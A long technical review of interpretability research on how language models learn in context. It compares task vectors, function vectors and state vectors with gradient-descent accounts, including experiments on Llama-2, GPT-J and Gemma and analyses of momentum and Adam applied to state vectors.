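In Llama-13B, the vector raises accuracy more than one demonstration does. The table gives accuracies in percent from Dong and colleagues' experiments, in which the vector comes from ten demonstrations and goes into a prompt that contains only the query.

| Type of task | One demonstration | Two demonstrations | Vector alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as capitals | 69.5 | 78.8 | 68.8 |
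| Letters and lists | 73.7 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Translation | 57.8 | 75.7 | 73.5 |
| Word forms and antonyms | 56.2 | 76.8 | 85.2 |

The vector's scores come from whichever layer worked best. This inflates them a little, but probably not enough to explain gaps of 12 to 29 points on three of the four types. A blend of ten demonstrations might be a clearer example than any one of them because it averages out their peculiarities. The conference version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* moves closer to this idea by renaming the conjecture "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations", and its abstract describes a demonstration distilled from the originals without mentioning a linear combination. The linear model doesn't explain why such a blend would be worth more than one example.

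Dong and colleagues also looked for the same two stages in a language model, using saliency maps, which multiply each attention weight by how strongly the loss depends on it. At layer 10, each answer received information mainly from its own demonstration. At layer 12, the last arrow received information from all the answers, and layer 13 was the best one for inserting the task vector. The stages occur in the same order as in the linear model, though the maps alone don't show what the layers do with this information. Task vectors also fail on most tasks that combine a mapping with its inverse, which fits the conjecture because a rank-one matrix cannot represent such a combination.

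The conjecture also explains why GPT-J's vector for the gerund task decodes to gerunds, since the vector's output half would be a blend of gerunds. It explains less clearly why LLaMA 13B's translation vector decodes to "English" and "translate", words that never appeared in the prompts.

In the linear model, every arrow contributes equally to the prediction, but Hendel and colleagues' experiments with conflicting tasks suggest that language models depend mostly on the last arrow. Dong and colleagues attribute this to causal attention, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last arrow can attend to the whole prompt.

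### Data for a learner

In Dong and colleagues' model, the network performs a kind of gradient descent, but mostly after the task vector has formed. The first layer only adds examples together, and the layers above it do the learning, using the vector as training data. In Li and colleagues' account, by contrast, the vector is the result of training done by the layers that produce it.

Saving a task vector would then be like saving a training example, not a trained model. In the small example above, the vector corresponds to the pair $(0.5, 0.5) \to (0.5, 1)$, and the trained parameters are the matrix that a gradient step makes from it. An experimenter could reuse either one for any query, so successful patching is consistent with both accounts. If Dong and colleagues are right, the vector is not a set of parameters trained by gradient descent, even if the network as a whole performs gradient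 descent.

Their model also fills a gap in Li and colleagues' derivation, which pairs each token's key with the same token's value and so never pairs "hot" with "cold". Once the first layer has combined the two words in a single token, that token's key can represent the input and its value can represent the output.

### Taking a function vector apart

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether pretrained models add up their examples in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*. A function vector is usually an average over many prompts, which hides what each demonstration contributes, so they computed one for each prompt by summing the outputs of the function-vector heads at the prompt's last token. They studied Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion, using prompts with three, five or ten demonstrations. Their main figures are for the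 smallest Gemma model.

To isolate demonstration $i$, they masked attention so that the last token could read only that demonstration and the query. The function vector from this masked run is the sub-vector $v_i$. They then used least squares to find the weights $w_i$ that best reconstruct the full vector:

$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,v_i.$$

Each position has a single weight, which is used for every prompt in a batch. The reconstructions had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 to the real vectors and a mean $R^2$, the share of variation explained, of at least 0.875.

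A single set of blend weights is not guaranteed to fit every prompt, because softmax attention weights change from prompt to prompt and masking can alter the last token's query vectors in higher layers. For one attention head with fixed attention weights, the fit would be trivial, because a head outputs a weighted sum by definition.

A control experiment by Wang and colleagues raises the more serious doubt. When they replaced each prompt's sub-vectors with sub-vectors from other prompts for the same task, the cosine similarity often still reached 0.80–0.85, with an $R^2$ of 0.70–0.80. Scrambling the sub-vectors' coordinates instead destroyed the fit. Much of a function vector is therefore common to all prompts for a task, as one would expect if it identified the task, and only a smaller part depends on the particular demonstrations.

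When Wang and colleagues injected the reconstructed vectors into prompts containing only the query, they recovered most of the full vectors' accuracy. In a preliminary check on two tasks with twenty demonstrations, the fit was often looser. For capitals in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, $R^2$ fell to 0.69, yet the reconstruction scored 12% higher than the real vector. Injection evidently works even when the vector has large errors, so it can't confirm the exact blend. Injecting the mismatched reconstructions too would be useful, since they might work almost as well.

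### Which examples get the weight

The fitted weights depend on whether the demonstrations can attend to one another. In the "isolated" condition below, Wang and colleagues blocked attention among the demonstrations and between the demonstrations and the query, but still let the last token attend to everything. The weights are for five demonstrations in the smallest Gemma model.

| Task | Demonstrations | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
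|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Isolated | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Capitals | Full model | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Past tense | Isolated | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Past tense | Full model | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Past tense, ambiguous | Isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Past tense, ambiguous | Full model | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

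(The published weights for parks and for French translation share an identical row of five numbers, so at least one of those rows is probably a mistake.)

With isolated demonstrations, later ones count for more, but this recency effect largely disappears in the full model. The attention of the function-vector heads changes in a similar way. Attention spread evenly over ten demonstrations would be centred at position 5.5. On the capitals task, the centre was at 5.98 with isolated demonstrations and at 5.44 in the full model.

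In the ambiguous prompts, some demonstrations fit more than one task. "Let → let" could show either the past tense or copying, while "make → made" rules out copying. The unambiguous examples came second and fourth, and those two positions received most of the weight in the full model. In prompts with ten demonstrations, the three unambiguous ones received 32% of the attention when isolated, close to the 30% an even split would give, and 61% in the full model.

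In other runs, the heads already favoured unambiguous examples when the demonstrations were isolated. Wang and colleagues traced this preference to the key vectors. When they replaced the keys of ambiguous examples with those of unambiguous examples from other prompts, attention again depended mostly on position.

### Where the heads attend and what they collect

If demonstrations can read earlier ones, this might improve the function vector by changing queries and keys, and so where the heads attend. Or it might change the values, and so what the heads collect. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by combining the queries and keys from one run with the values from another. Let $F(a,b)$ be the best accuracy after injection, where $a$ stands for queries and keys, $b$ for values, 0 for the isolated run and 1 for the full model. The effect of queries and keys is then

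$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big],$$

the average gain from switching them to the full model under the two kinds of values. The effect of values, $\phi_V$, has the same form. Wang and colleagues counted an effect as active if it was at least 0.05, or five percentage points. They counted the combinations of model, task, number of demonstrations and placement of examples in which each was active.

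| Prompts | Queries and keys only | Values only | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 93 | 3 | 53 | 31 | 180 |
| Ordinary | 25 | 5 | 12 | 48 | 90 |

On ambiguous prompts, queries and keys were active in 146 of 180 cases, and values in 56. New values sometimes lowered accuracy. On ordinary prompts, letting the demonstrations attend to each other often made little difference, whether through queries and keys or through values.

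Wang and colleagues also tested what determines the last token's query vector. On most ambiguous tasks, a query vector computed after unrelated demonstrations moved attention back towards the ambiguous examples, while one computed with a different query word mainly changed how much attention the examples received overall. Capitalisation was the exception, because in that task the query word itself helped to determine which examples were useful.

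Wang and colleagues propose a small theoretical model that behaves similarly. It has one softmax attention layer and must tell two known tasks apart. In its best solution, every unambiguous example of a task supplies the same vector, and ambiguous examples get no attention if an unambiguous one is present. Such a blend identifies a known task, so the two accounts are compatible. In the real models, however, 39% of the attention still went to ambiguous examples in the case with ten demonstrations.

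### How the weights compare with gradient descent

A gradient computed on a batch is a sum with one term per example, so the gradient account predicts that function vectors should be additive. But so does any account in which attention averages the examples without computing an error. The weights in the sum are more informative. For linear regression, *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) gives the prediction after one full-batch step from zero weights as

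$$\hat y_{T+1} = \eta\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t\,(x_t\cdot x_{T+1}).$$

Under gradient descent, every example has the same learning rate $\eta$. An example counts for more if its input resembles the query, but its position in the prompt and the ambiguity of the other examples don't affect its weight. Wang and colleagues fitted their weights over many prompts, so differences in resemblance should average out, leaving the five weights about equal. Instead, the last example's weight in the capitals task is twice the first's when the demonstrations are isolated, and clear examples dominate in the full model when others are ambiguous. Wang and colleagues contrast the preference they found for examples that identify the task with attention based on resemblance to the query, which much of the theory assumes.

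With several full-batch steps, the examples would influence one another. The error in the second step is $y_t - W_1x_t$, and $W_1$ depends on all the examples. If most of them are consistent with copying, "make → made" might have a larger error than "let → let" and so contribute more to that step. The order of the examples would still make no difference.

Order does matter if the learner applies the delta rule to one example at a time, as in online gradient descent:

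$$W_i = W_{i-1} + \eta\,(y_i - W_{i-1}x_i)\,x_i^T.$$

Each new example can partly overwrite the effect of earlier ones. In the simplest case, where all the inputs are nearly the same unit vector, each update shrinks the earlier contributions by a factor of $1-\eta$. If $\eta = 0.16$ and the last weight is 0.31, the five weights are 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.26 and 0.31. The measured weights for capitals with isolated demonstrations are 0.16, 0.20, 0.21, 0.25 and 0.31.

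This close match is misleading because it occurs when tokens in one demonstration cannot attend to other demonstrations, and so cannot compute an error relative to what was learned from earlier ones. The same decay would appear without any learning if the last token attended more to nearby tokens. Most of the decay disappears when demonstrations can attend to earlier ones, which sequential learning would seem to require.

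Wang and colleagues found that the gains came mostly through queries and keys, which is further evidence against online updates. In the formula above, $x_i$ acts as the key and $\eta(y_i - W_{i-1}x_i)$ as the value, so earlier examples can affect a later one only through its value. The same is true of several full-batch steps on a squared error. The finding doesn't rule out GD++, which also changes the inputs and so could change the keys.

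*Learning without training* (2025) shows that the weight changes it attributes to successive context tokens have the form of online gradient descent, with a different loss at each step. As with a single step, though, any sequence of added updates can be written this way by choosing a linear loss for each update afterwards, as the paper acknowledges. A preference for recent or clear examples would fit this description, but so would the opposite preference. *Learning without training* also notes that demonstrations made of input-output pairs provide a least-squares objective for comparison. Wang and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with plain gradient descent on that objective, whether it processes the examples in one batch or one at a time.

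## Whether optimisation methods improve the vector in Llama-2 and GPT-J

If a state vector resembles trained parameters, techniques that improve those parameters might improve the vector too. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 and GPT-J by averaging state vectors, applying momentum and three other optimisers, and combining vectors from up to a hundred examples. Such methods can also work for reasons unrelated to gradients, so it matters what each one does to the vector.

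### Twelve tasks with one-token answers

In four of the twelve tasks, the model has to change the form or meaning of a word (antonyms, capitalisation, past tenses and plurals), and in one it has to translate from English to French. In the other seven, it has to name a country's capital, the topic of a news item, a person's sport, instrument or occupation, the company behind a product, or the country where a landmark is.

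For each task, Li and colleagues drew ten demonstrations and one dummy query at random. They split the remaining examples 7:3 into a test set and a development set, and used the development set to choose $L$. They scored only the first token of each answer and ran everything with five random seeds.

In the zero-shot setting, the vector goes into a prompt that contains only the query. In the few-shot setting, the demonstrations stay in the prompt, so the layers above $L$ can still attend to them. An unmodified state vector has the same effect as a task vector, so the task vector's score is the baseline for both optimisation methods.

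### Averaging over seven arrows

A prompt with ten demonstrations and a dummy query contains eleven arrows. Let $\mathcal V_i$ be the state vector from the arrow that follows $i$ complete demonstrations and one more input. The usual state vector is $\mathcal V_{10}$, from the last arrow. In what Li and colleagues call inner optimisation, they average the vectors from the last seven arrows:

$$\overline{\mathcal V} = \tfrac17\,(\mathcal V_4 + \mathcal V_5 + \dots + \mathcal V_{10}).$$

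They leave out the earlier vectors because those perform poorly, having so few demonstrations before them.

All seven vectors come from one run of the model. Each arrow follows a different input, which acts as the query for that arrow. In "hot → cold, up → down, day → night", for instance, "day" is the query for the third arrow. Averaging the vectors therefore spreads the influence of the query over seven words, but each vector draws on an average of seven demonstrations instead of ten.

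The idea comes from model soups, in which researchers fine-tune several copies of a model and average their weights. The comparison is loose because the copies in a soup come from separate training runs. If state vectors are trained parameters, then $\mathcal V_4$ to $\mathcal V_{10}$ are more like checkpoints saved during one run.

### Adding momentum

Li and colleagues treat the difference between neighbouring state vectors as the influence of the demonstration between them, "akin to the gradient":

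$$E_i = \mathcal V_i - \mathcal V_{i-1}.$$

They then combine these differences with a momentum rule, in which older differences count for less, and add the result to the averaged vector:

$$\widehat{\mathcal V} = \overline{\mathcal V} + \mathrm{opt}(E_2,\dots,E_N).$$

The retention rate, which sets how much of the earlier momentum is kept at each step, was 0.5, chosen from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Every momentum result below also includes the averaging.

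### Accuracy on the query alone

The table gives the average zero-shot accuracy, in percent, on the six tasks in the main results. The last row shows ordinary in-context learning with ten demonstrations in the prompt.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | GPT-J-6B |
|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Function vector | 22.8 | 24.4 |
| Task vector | 53.7 | 35.6 |
| State vector, averaged | 63.9 | 41.5 |
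| State vector, averaged, with momentum | 65.2 | 43.9 |
| Ordinary in-context learning | 72.5 | 55.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging, which adds 10.2 points in Llama-2 and 5.9 in GPT-J. Momentum adds another 1.3 and 2.4. The prompt is shorter without demonstrations, so the model runs about three times as fast as with ordinary in-context learning.

The individual tasks suggest why averaging helps. These are the results for Llama-2, with standard deviations.

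| Task | Task vector | Averaged | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 56.2 ± 2.8 | 61.0 ± 1.0 | 60.4 ± 0.7 |
| English to French | 63.2 ± 3.6 | 66.5 ± 2.2 | 67.5 ± 1.8 |
| Person's instrument | 61.8 ± 8.4 | 67.4 ± 2.6 | 68.7 ± 1.6 |
| Person's occupation | 27.9 ± 15.2 | 42.7 ± 4.2 | 45.6 ± 5.9 |
| Product's company | 55.5 ± 20.1 | 64.5 ± 10.6 | 71.3 ± 3.6 |
| Landmark's country | 57.8 ± 26.3 | 81.0 ± 1.7 | 77.7 ± 1.8 |

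The last three tasks, where the task vector was least reliable, contribute over three quarters of the total gain from averaging. Averaging also made accuracy less sensitive to the choice of demonstrations and dummy query. On landmarks, the task vector must have worked well with some choices and failed badly with others, and averaging almost removed this variation. One would expect this if the average mainly cancels noise from the query words.

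GPT-J fits this pattern less well. Its task vector was least reliable on occupations, with a standard deviation of 18.6, but averaging raised accuracy there by only 1.7 points, compared with 20.6 points on landmarks.

The extra gain from momentum is uneven too. Compared with averaging alone, momentum lowers accuracy on antonyms and landmarks in both models. In GPT-J it raises accuracy on occupations from 30.0% to 42.4%, but the other five tasks gain only 0.4 points on average. Oddly, 42.4% is well above GPT-J's 29.3% on occupations with the demonstrations in its prompt.

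### All twelve tasks

Li and colleagues highlight the results on the six main tasks, where the vector with momentum reaches 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning in Llama-2 and 78% in GPT-J. Over all twelve tasks, it reaches 92% in Llama-2 (76.3 against 83.1) but only 68% in GPT-J (49.7 against 73.1).

GPT-J's share falls because it does some of the other six tasks almost perfectly with demonstrations but much worse with the vector. Its accuracy falls from 96.9% with demonstrations to 45.9% with the vector on past tenses, and from 99.3% to 58.6% on capitalisation. These tasks are simple and regular, so one would expect a compressed set of trained parameters to do well on them.

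Over the twelve tasks in Llama-2, the gain from momentum over averaging also shrinks to 0.3 points.

Function vectors beat both versions of the state vector on five of GPT-J's twelve tasks:

| GPT-J task, query alone | Function vector | Averaged state vector | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 63.1 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| Capitalisation | 66.3 | 58.2 | 58.6 |
| Plural | 69.3 | 61.9 | 62.5 |
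| Country's capital | 57.0 | 45.5 | 52.9 |
| Product's company | 46.3 | 42.8 | 44.2 |

State vectors score higher than function vectors on average because function vectors almost completely fail on some tasks about people. When the task is to name a person's sport, GPT-J gets 0.8% with the function vector and 51.4% with the state vector and momentum. Function vectors may also be at a disadvantage in Llama-2 because Li and colleagues describe using the ten heads with the largest causal effects, whereas Todd and colleagues used twenty in Llama-2-7B.

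The vector also works outside the arrow format. When asked "What instrument did X play?", where X is a musician, Llama-2 gave the right instrument within five tokens 8.7% of the time without the vector and 67.3% with it. With the English-to-French vector, the model answered "What is the meaning of biography?" with "It is biographie."

### With the demonstrations still in the prompt

In the few-shot setting, the prompt already contains the demonstrations, so a vector can add less. These twelve-task averages show that an ordinary task vector slightly lowers accuracy, while the state vector with momentum slightly raises it.

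| Method, few-shot | Llama-2-7B | GPT-J-6B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary in-context learning | 83.1 | 73.1 |
| Task vector | 81.5 | 71.7 |
| State vector, averaged | 83.3 | 73.6 |
| State vector, averaged, with momentum | 83.8 | 74.4 |

The gains over ordinary in-context learning are 0.7 and 1.3 points, and they depend on a few tasks. In GPT-J, the score on one task (a person's instrument) rises from 44.7% to 51.9%, which accounts for about three quarters of the gain on the six main tasks. Li and colleagues report that their results are significant at the 5% level, but they don't name the test or say which methods it compares.

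They also note that averaging can lower few-shot accuracy, because it mixes the other inputs in the prompt into the vector and so distracts the model from the real query.

### Larger models

The methods also help in Llama-2-13B and in a compressed version of Llama-2-70B. Li and colleagues tested these models on antonyms, French translation and musicians' instruments. The row for Llama-2-7B averages its results on the same three tasks.

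| Model, query alone | Task vector | Averaged | With momentum | Ordinary in-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.4 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 49.1 | 54.7 | 57.4 | 72.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 58.5 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 76.9 |

Both steps improve accuracy in all three models, but the best vector recovers a smaller share of in-context learning in the two larger models. It recovers 93% in the smallest model, 80% in the 13B model and 85% in the largest. On antonyms, the 13B model scores 47.9% with the best state vector, hardly better than the 47.1% it scores with a function vector. Larger models learn more from the same ten demonstrations, but one vector doesn't necessarily capture the extra learning.

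### Choosing the layer

In Llama-2-7B, zero-shot accuracy rises as $L$ increases to 14, then falls. Li and colleagues suggest that beyond this point the vector increasingly contains the model's answer to the dummy query, which is noise for any other query.

Hendel and colleagues found the same kind of peak with task vectors, so the peak does not particularly support the gradient account. It also may not reflect a limit of the model. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained vectors on an explicit loss in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, and these vectors still had some effect at late layers in Llama-3.1-8B, where extracted vectors mostly fail.

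### Momentum as a weighted sum

Li and colleagues do not spell out the momentum rule that they call $\mathrm{opt}$. Their slides describe it only as a method that "iteratively updates the state vector". The calculation below is not theirs. It uses the textbook rule, in which each new velocity is half the previous one plus the latest difference:

$$m_i = 0.5\,m_{i-1} + E_i, \qquad m_1 = 0.$$

With four state vectors, the final velocity is

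$$m_4 = E_4 + 0.5\,E_3 + 0.25\,E_2 = \mathcal V_4 - 0.5\,\mathcal V_3 - 0.25\,\mathcal V_2 - 0.25\,\mathcal V_1.$$

Adding the average of the four vectors gives

$$\widehat{\mathcal V} = 1.25\,\mathcal V_4 - 0.25\,\mathcal V_3 = \mathcal V_4 + 0.25\,(\mathcal V_4 - \mathcal V_3).$$

The result is therefore the last state vector plus a quarter of the most recent change. The two oldest vectors have weights of exactly zero only because there are four vectors and the retention rate is 0.5. With seven vectors, the last three have weights of about 1.14, −0.36 and −0.11, from newest to oldest, and the four oldest have small positive weights.

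Other versions of momentum give different weights. Some implementations multiply each new difference by one minus the retention rate, a step called damping. Others would add every velocity to the vector in turn instead of only the last one. The weights for four vectors and a retention rate of 0.5 are as follows.

| Rule | $\mathcal V_1$ | $\mathcal V_2$ | $\mathcal V_3$ | $\mathcal V_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
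| Final velocity, undamped | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Final velocity, damped | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.75 |
| All velocities in turn, undamped | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

All three rules produce a fixed weighted sum of the state vectors. The weights add up to one because each difference adds one vector and subtracts another. They depend only on the number of vectors and the retention rate, not on the task or the model's performance. The rules don't compute a loss or test whether a step improves performance.

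The damped rule has no negative weights here, so it is an average that gives the most weight to the last arrow, while the undamped rules extrapolate. The published description does not specify a detail that determines whether the experiments averaged or extrapolated.

If the seven state vectors contained independent errors of equal size, plain averaging would reduce the standard deviation of the error to 0.38 times that of a single vector. Momentum with the final velocity would give 0.69 times with damping and 1.22 times without. If the undamped rule amplified errors this way, accuracy would be expected to vary more between seeds than with the task vector. In Llama-2 it varies much less, with an average standard deviation across the six tasks of 2.6 points, compared with 12.7 for the task vector. So either the implementation differs from the undamped rule, or the errors are far from independent.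 Accuracy is also only an indirect measure of error in the vector, since the vector can contain a lot of error before the model's answer changes.

Averaging could improve the vector even if no gradient is involved. In the linear model of Dong and colleagues, the vectors at the arrows contain different weighted sums of the demonstrations. An average of these vectors is another weighted sum, so averaging could help if the vector is a blend of examples. It could also help if the vector identifies a task, because each arrow would then provide a separate, noisy estimate of the task.

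Li and colleagues applied momentum directly to task vectors in a preliminary experiment and found no average improvement. They suspect that task vectors are too unstable. Another possible reason is that the state vector stores each layer's activations separately, so each feed-forward part can process an averaged or extrapolated input, whereas changing the task vector alters only the final hidden state. Their tables don't include a task vector averaged over the same seven arrows, which would show how much of the gain comes from averaging and how much from keeping the layers separate.

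### Whether there is a direction to extrapolate

Extrapolation makes sense if each additional demonstration moves the state vector in roughly the same direction. To look for this movement, Li and colleagues projected state vectors onto two dimensions for antonyms, French translation and product companies in Llama-2, and for antonyms and French translation in GPT-J.

Vectors from the same position in the prompt clustered together, even though the prompts contained different examples. The cluster for the first example lay far from the rest, and the later clusters shifted gradually as the position increased. Li and colleagues interpret this shift as a build-up of task information and think it explains why momentum helps.

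The clusters are consistent with this, but position alone could also produce them. A later arrow has more tokens to attend to, and attention in these models depends on token position. A useful control would be to shuffle the outputs among the inputs, as Todd and colleagues did. If the clusters still moved the same way, the movement would not be evidence of learning.

Extrapolation could also be tested directly. If momentum predicts the effect of further demonstrations, a vector extracted from twelve or more demonstrations should be closer to the vector extrapolated from ten than to $\mathcal V_{10}$.

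### Adagrad, RMSprop and Adam

If the state vector behaved like trained parameters, the other optimisers that Li and colleagues tried in place of momentum might work as well. Adagrad, RMSprop and Adam adapt the step size for each coordinate to the sizes of its past gradients. The table gives average accuracy in percent for Llama-2.

| Method | Query alone | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 0.2 | 71.0 |
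| Task vector | 52.9 | 68.5 |
| State vector, momentum | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| State vector, Adagrad | 11.7 | 16.1 |
| State vector, Adam | 6.7 | 10.6 |
| State vector, RMSprop | 0.8 | 1.5 |

These optimisers erase the useful part of the vector and also make the vector harmful. Llama-2 gets 71.0% with demonstrations in the prompt and no vector, but only 1.5% with demonstrations and the RMSprop vector. The altered vector evidently disrupts the layers above $L$ so much that they can no longer use the demonstrations, even though they still have access to them.

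Li and colleagues inferred from this failure that the vector differs from gradient-trained parameters, but this inference appears only in an earlier version of their paper. The published version gives two other reasons for the failure: adaptive step sizes need a longer history than a handful of differences, and these optimisers have more settings to choose. Li and colleagues used settings common in ordinary training, and they say in the earlier version that they lacked the computing power for an exhaustive search.

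A more specific cause may be that Adam rescales the coordinates, though nobody has tested this inference here. Suppose the first difference is $(3,\ 0.03,\ -0.01)$. Momentum keeps these proportions. Adam's first step divides each coordinate by its own size, so with a learning rate of 1 the step is very nearly $(1,\ 1,\ -1)$. The two coordinates that had hardly changed now move about as far as the one that changed most. Many of the small changes in a state vector with 57,344 coordinates may be noise, which this rescaling would inflate.

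Rescaling would also fit the order of the results. If all three optimisers have the same learning rate and a coordinate's difference stays constant, then on the sixth step Adagrad moves that coordinate by 0.41 times the learning rate, Adam by 1 times and RMSprop, with a common decay setting of 0.99, by about 4.1 times. The optimisers with larger steps have lower accuracy. But Li and colleagues don't report the learning rates, so this agreement could be a coincidence.

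Unlike the adaptive optimisers, momentum can only produce weighted sums of state vectors that the model computed. If the weights are moderate, the result is likely to stay close to states that the later layers can handle.

Ordinary training also computes a new gradient after every step, so it can correct a step that went too far. Here all the differences are fixed before the optimiser starts. Adam's failure therefore doesn't show that it is unsuited to vectors inside a transformer. Yang and colleagues trained their vectors with AdamW, a variant of Adam, but they had a loss to minimise.

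The experiment is weak evidence against the gradient account, because it mostly tests whether adaptive rules can process a short, fixed list of differences. For the same reason, the success of momentum is weak evidence for that account.

### Combining a hundred examples

Li and colleagues also used state vectors to combine more examples than they could fit in one prompt. Their divide-and-conquer method has two stages:

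1. Divide the examples at random into groups. In each group, pick one example as the dummy query, run the model on the others followed by this query, and save the state vector at its arrow.
2. Pair each group's dummy query with its correct output and put these pairs into a new prompt, followed by a fresh dummy query. While the model reads this prompt, replace the attention outputs at each pair's arrow with the state vector of its group. Then extract the final state vector from the last arrow.

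For example, a group might supply the pair "hot → cold". In the second run, the arrow in this pair would contain the state the model had reached after reading the rest of the group. The last arrow can attend to the arrow from each group and so combine the groups.

The comparison method averages the groups' state vectors. Li and colleagues tested both methods with 10 to 100 examples, on six tasks in Llama-2-7B and GPT-J and on four tasks in each of the larger Llama-2 models. Both methods did worse than ordinary in-context learning at first and improved as the number of examples grew. Divide-and-conquer did worse than averaging with few examples but better with many. Its weaker results with few examples are expected, because with few groups the second prompt contains very few demonstrations.

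The limited context window is a stronger reason to compress the examples for some tasks than for others. A hundred news items would probably exceed the context window of Llama-2-7B or GPT-J, but a hundred word pairs would take only about a thousand tokens. For antonyms, an experimenter could therefore compare the vector with ordinary in-context learning on all hundred pairs.

In the linear dual form of the gradient account, every demonstration token contributes one term to a sum, so one could add or average the updates from separate groups. Divide-and-conquer instead passes the groups' vectors through the model again, including its softmax and feed-forward parts. This second pass has no obvious counterpart in gradient descent, but it works better when there are many examples.

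### State vectors in newer models

In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) compared the state vector with three other methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using thirty demonstrations and four text-classification tasks. As well as accuracy, they measured how far the model's probabilities with each vector differed from its probabilities with the demonstrations. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Lower divergence went with higher accuracy for all four methods.

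They then designed a method to reduce this divergence. They ran the model on a set of unlabelled queries, once with the demonstrations and once without, and recorded the last token's final hidden state, $h_{\text{icl}}$ or $h_{\text{zs}}$. With ridge regression they fitted a matrix $W$ such that

$$W h_{\text{zs}}(x) \approx h_{\text{icl}}(x) - h_{\text{zs}}(x).$$

For a new query, the method adds $W h_{\text{zs}}(x)$ to the hidden state. Across eight classification benchmarks and five models, this improved average accuracy by 9.2% compared with existing task-vector methods.

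Kwon and colleagues store a matrix and use it to compute a new vector for each query, whereas a state vector is more like the output of such a matrix for one dummy query. Averaging over seven arrows makes that output less dependent on any one word, but it can't recover the matrix. The fitted matrix is also closer to trained parameters in the usual sense. However, they fitted it by regression outside the model, so it doesn't show that the model computes anything similar while reading the demonstrations.

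## Whether in-context learning in pretrained models behaves like gradient descent

Two claims get mixed up in this debate. One is that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out gradient descent in a forward pass. The other is that models such as LLaMA, trained to predict the next token of ordinary text, do this when they read demonstrations. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that results about what transformers can do offer little support for the claim about pretrained models.

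### A layer that takes a gradient step

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, gives explicit weights for a linear attention layer that performs one gradient step. Each demonstration is a single token $(x_i, y_i)$ with the input in one half and the output in the other. The weights are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\,I,$$

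where $W_0$ is the linear model to be trained, $N$ is the number of demonstrations and $P$ maps the head's output into the hidden state. Keys and queries keep only the input half of a token. The value of demonstration $i$ is $W_0x_i - y_i$ in the output half, which is the error that $W_0$ makes on that demonstration. The layer therefore adds to the output half of token $j$

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (W_0x_i - y_i)(x_i\cdot x_j) = -\Delta W\,x_j,$$

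and $\Delta W$ is exactly the change that one gradient step on the mean squared error would make to $W_0$. The query's token starts with $-W_0x_{\text{test}}$ in its output half and ends with $-(W_0+\Delta W)\,x_{\text{test}}$. Flipping the sign gives the trained model's prediction.

Unlike the dual form behind the state vector, this construction has a definite loss and a value matrix that computes the error. The result of the training ends up in the query's prediction and the demonstrations' targets. For example, with $W_0 = 0$, $\eta = 1$ and two demonstrations, $(1,0)\to 2$ and $(0,1)\to 1$, the correct weights are $(2,1)$ and the correct answer for the query $(1,1)$ is 3. One layer computes the effect of $\Delta W = (1, 0.5)$ and predicts 1.5. It also reduces the demonstrations' targets to the remaining errors, 1 and 0.5. A second layer with the same weights brings the prediction to 2.25,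 and a third brings it to 2.625.

As in the dual form, the query's token contains only the result of applying the trained weights to this query. If an experimenter patched that token's state after one layer into a run on the query $(1,0)$ without demonstrations, the network would still output 1.5, although the trained weights $(1, 0.5)$ would give 1. Task vectors transfer to new queries, so they can't be the output of this circuit. They could still be an input to it, as in the linear model of Dong and colleagues, where later layers use the vector as one more demonstration.

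### What networks trained on regression learn

Weights written by hand prove only that the computation is possible. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples of ten-dimensional inputs, and compared it with one gradient step whose learning rate they tuned on 10,000 problems. The two had the same loss and made nearly the same predictions. After a correction for scale, the trained weights were so close to the handwritten ones that the average of the two performed equally well. When the inputs were larger than in training, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way.

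Deeper linear networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and matched GD++. When inputs and outputs came as separate tokens, a two-layer network matched only one gradient step, apparently because it needed its first layer to join each input to its output.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved part of this pattern. For normally distributed inputs and tasks, the lowest training loss that a single linear attention layer can reach belongs to a layer that takes one preconditioned gradient step, meaning that the step size differs between directions. In a direction where the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$, the step size is

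$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k},$$

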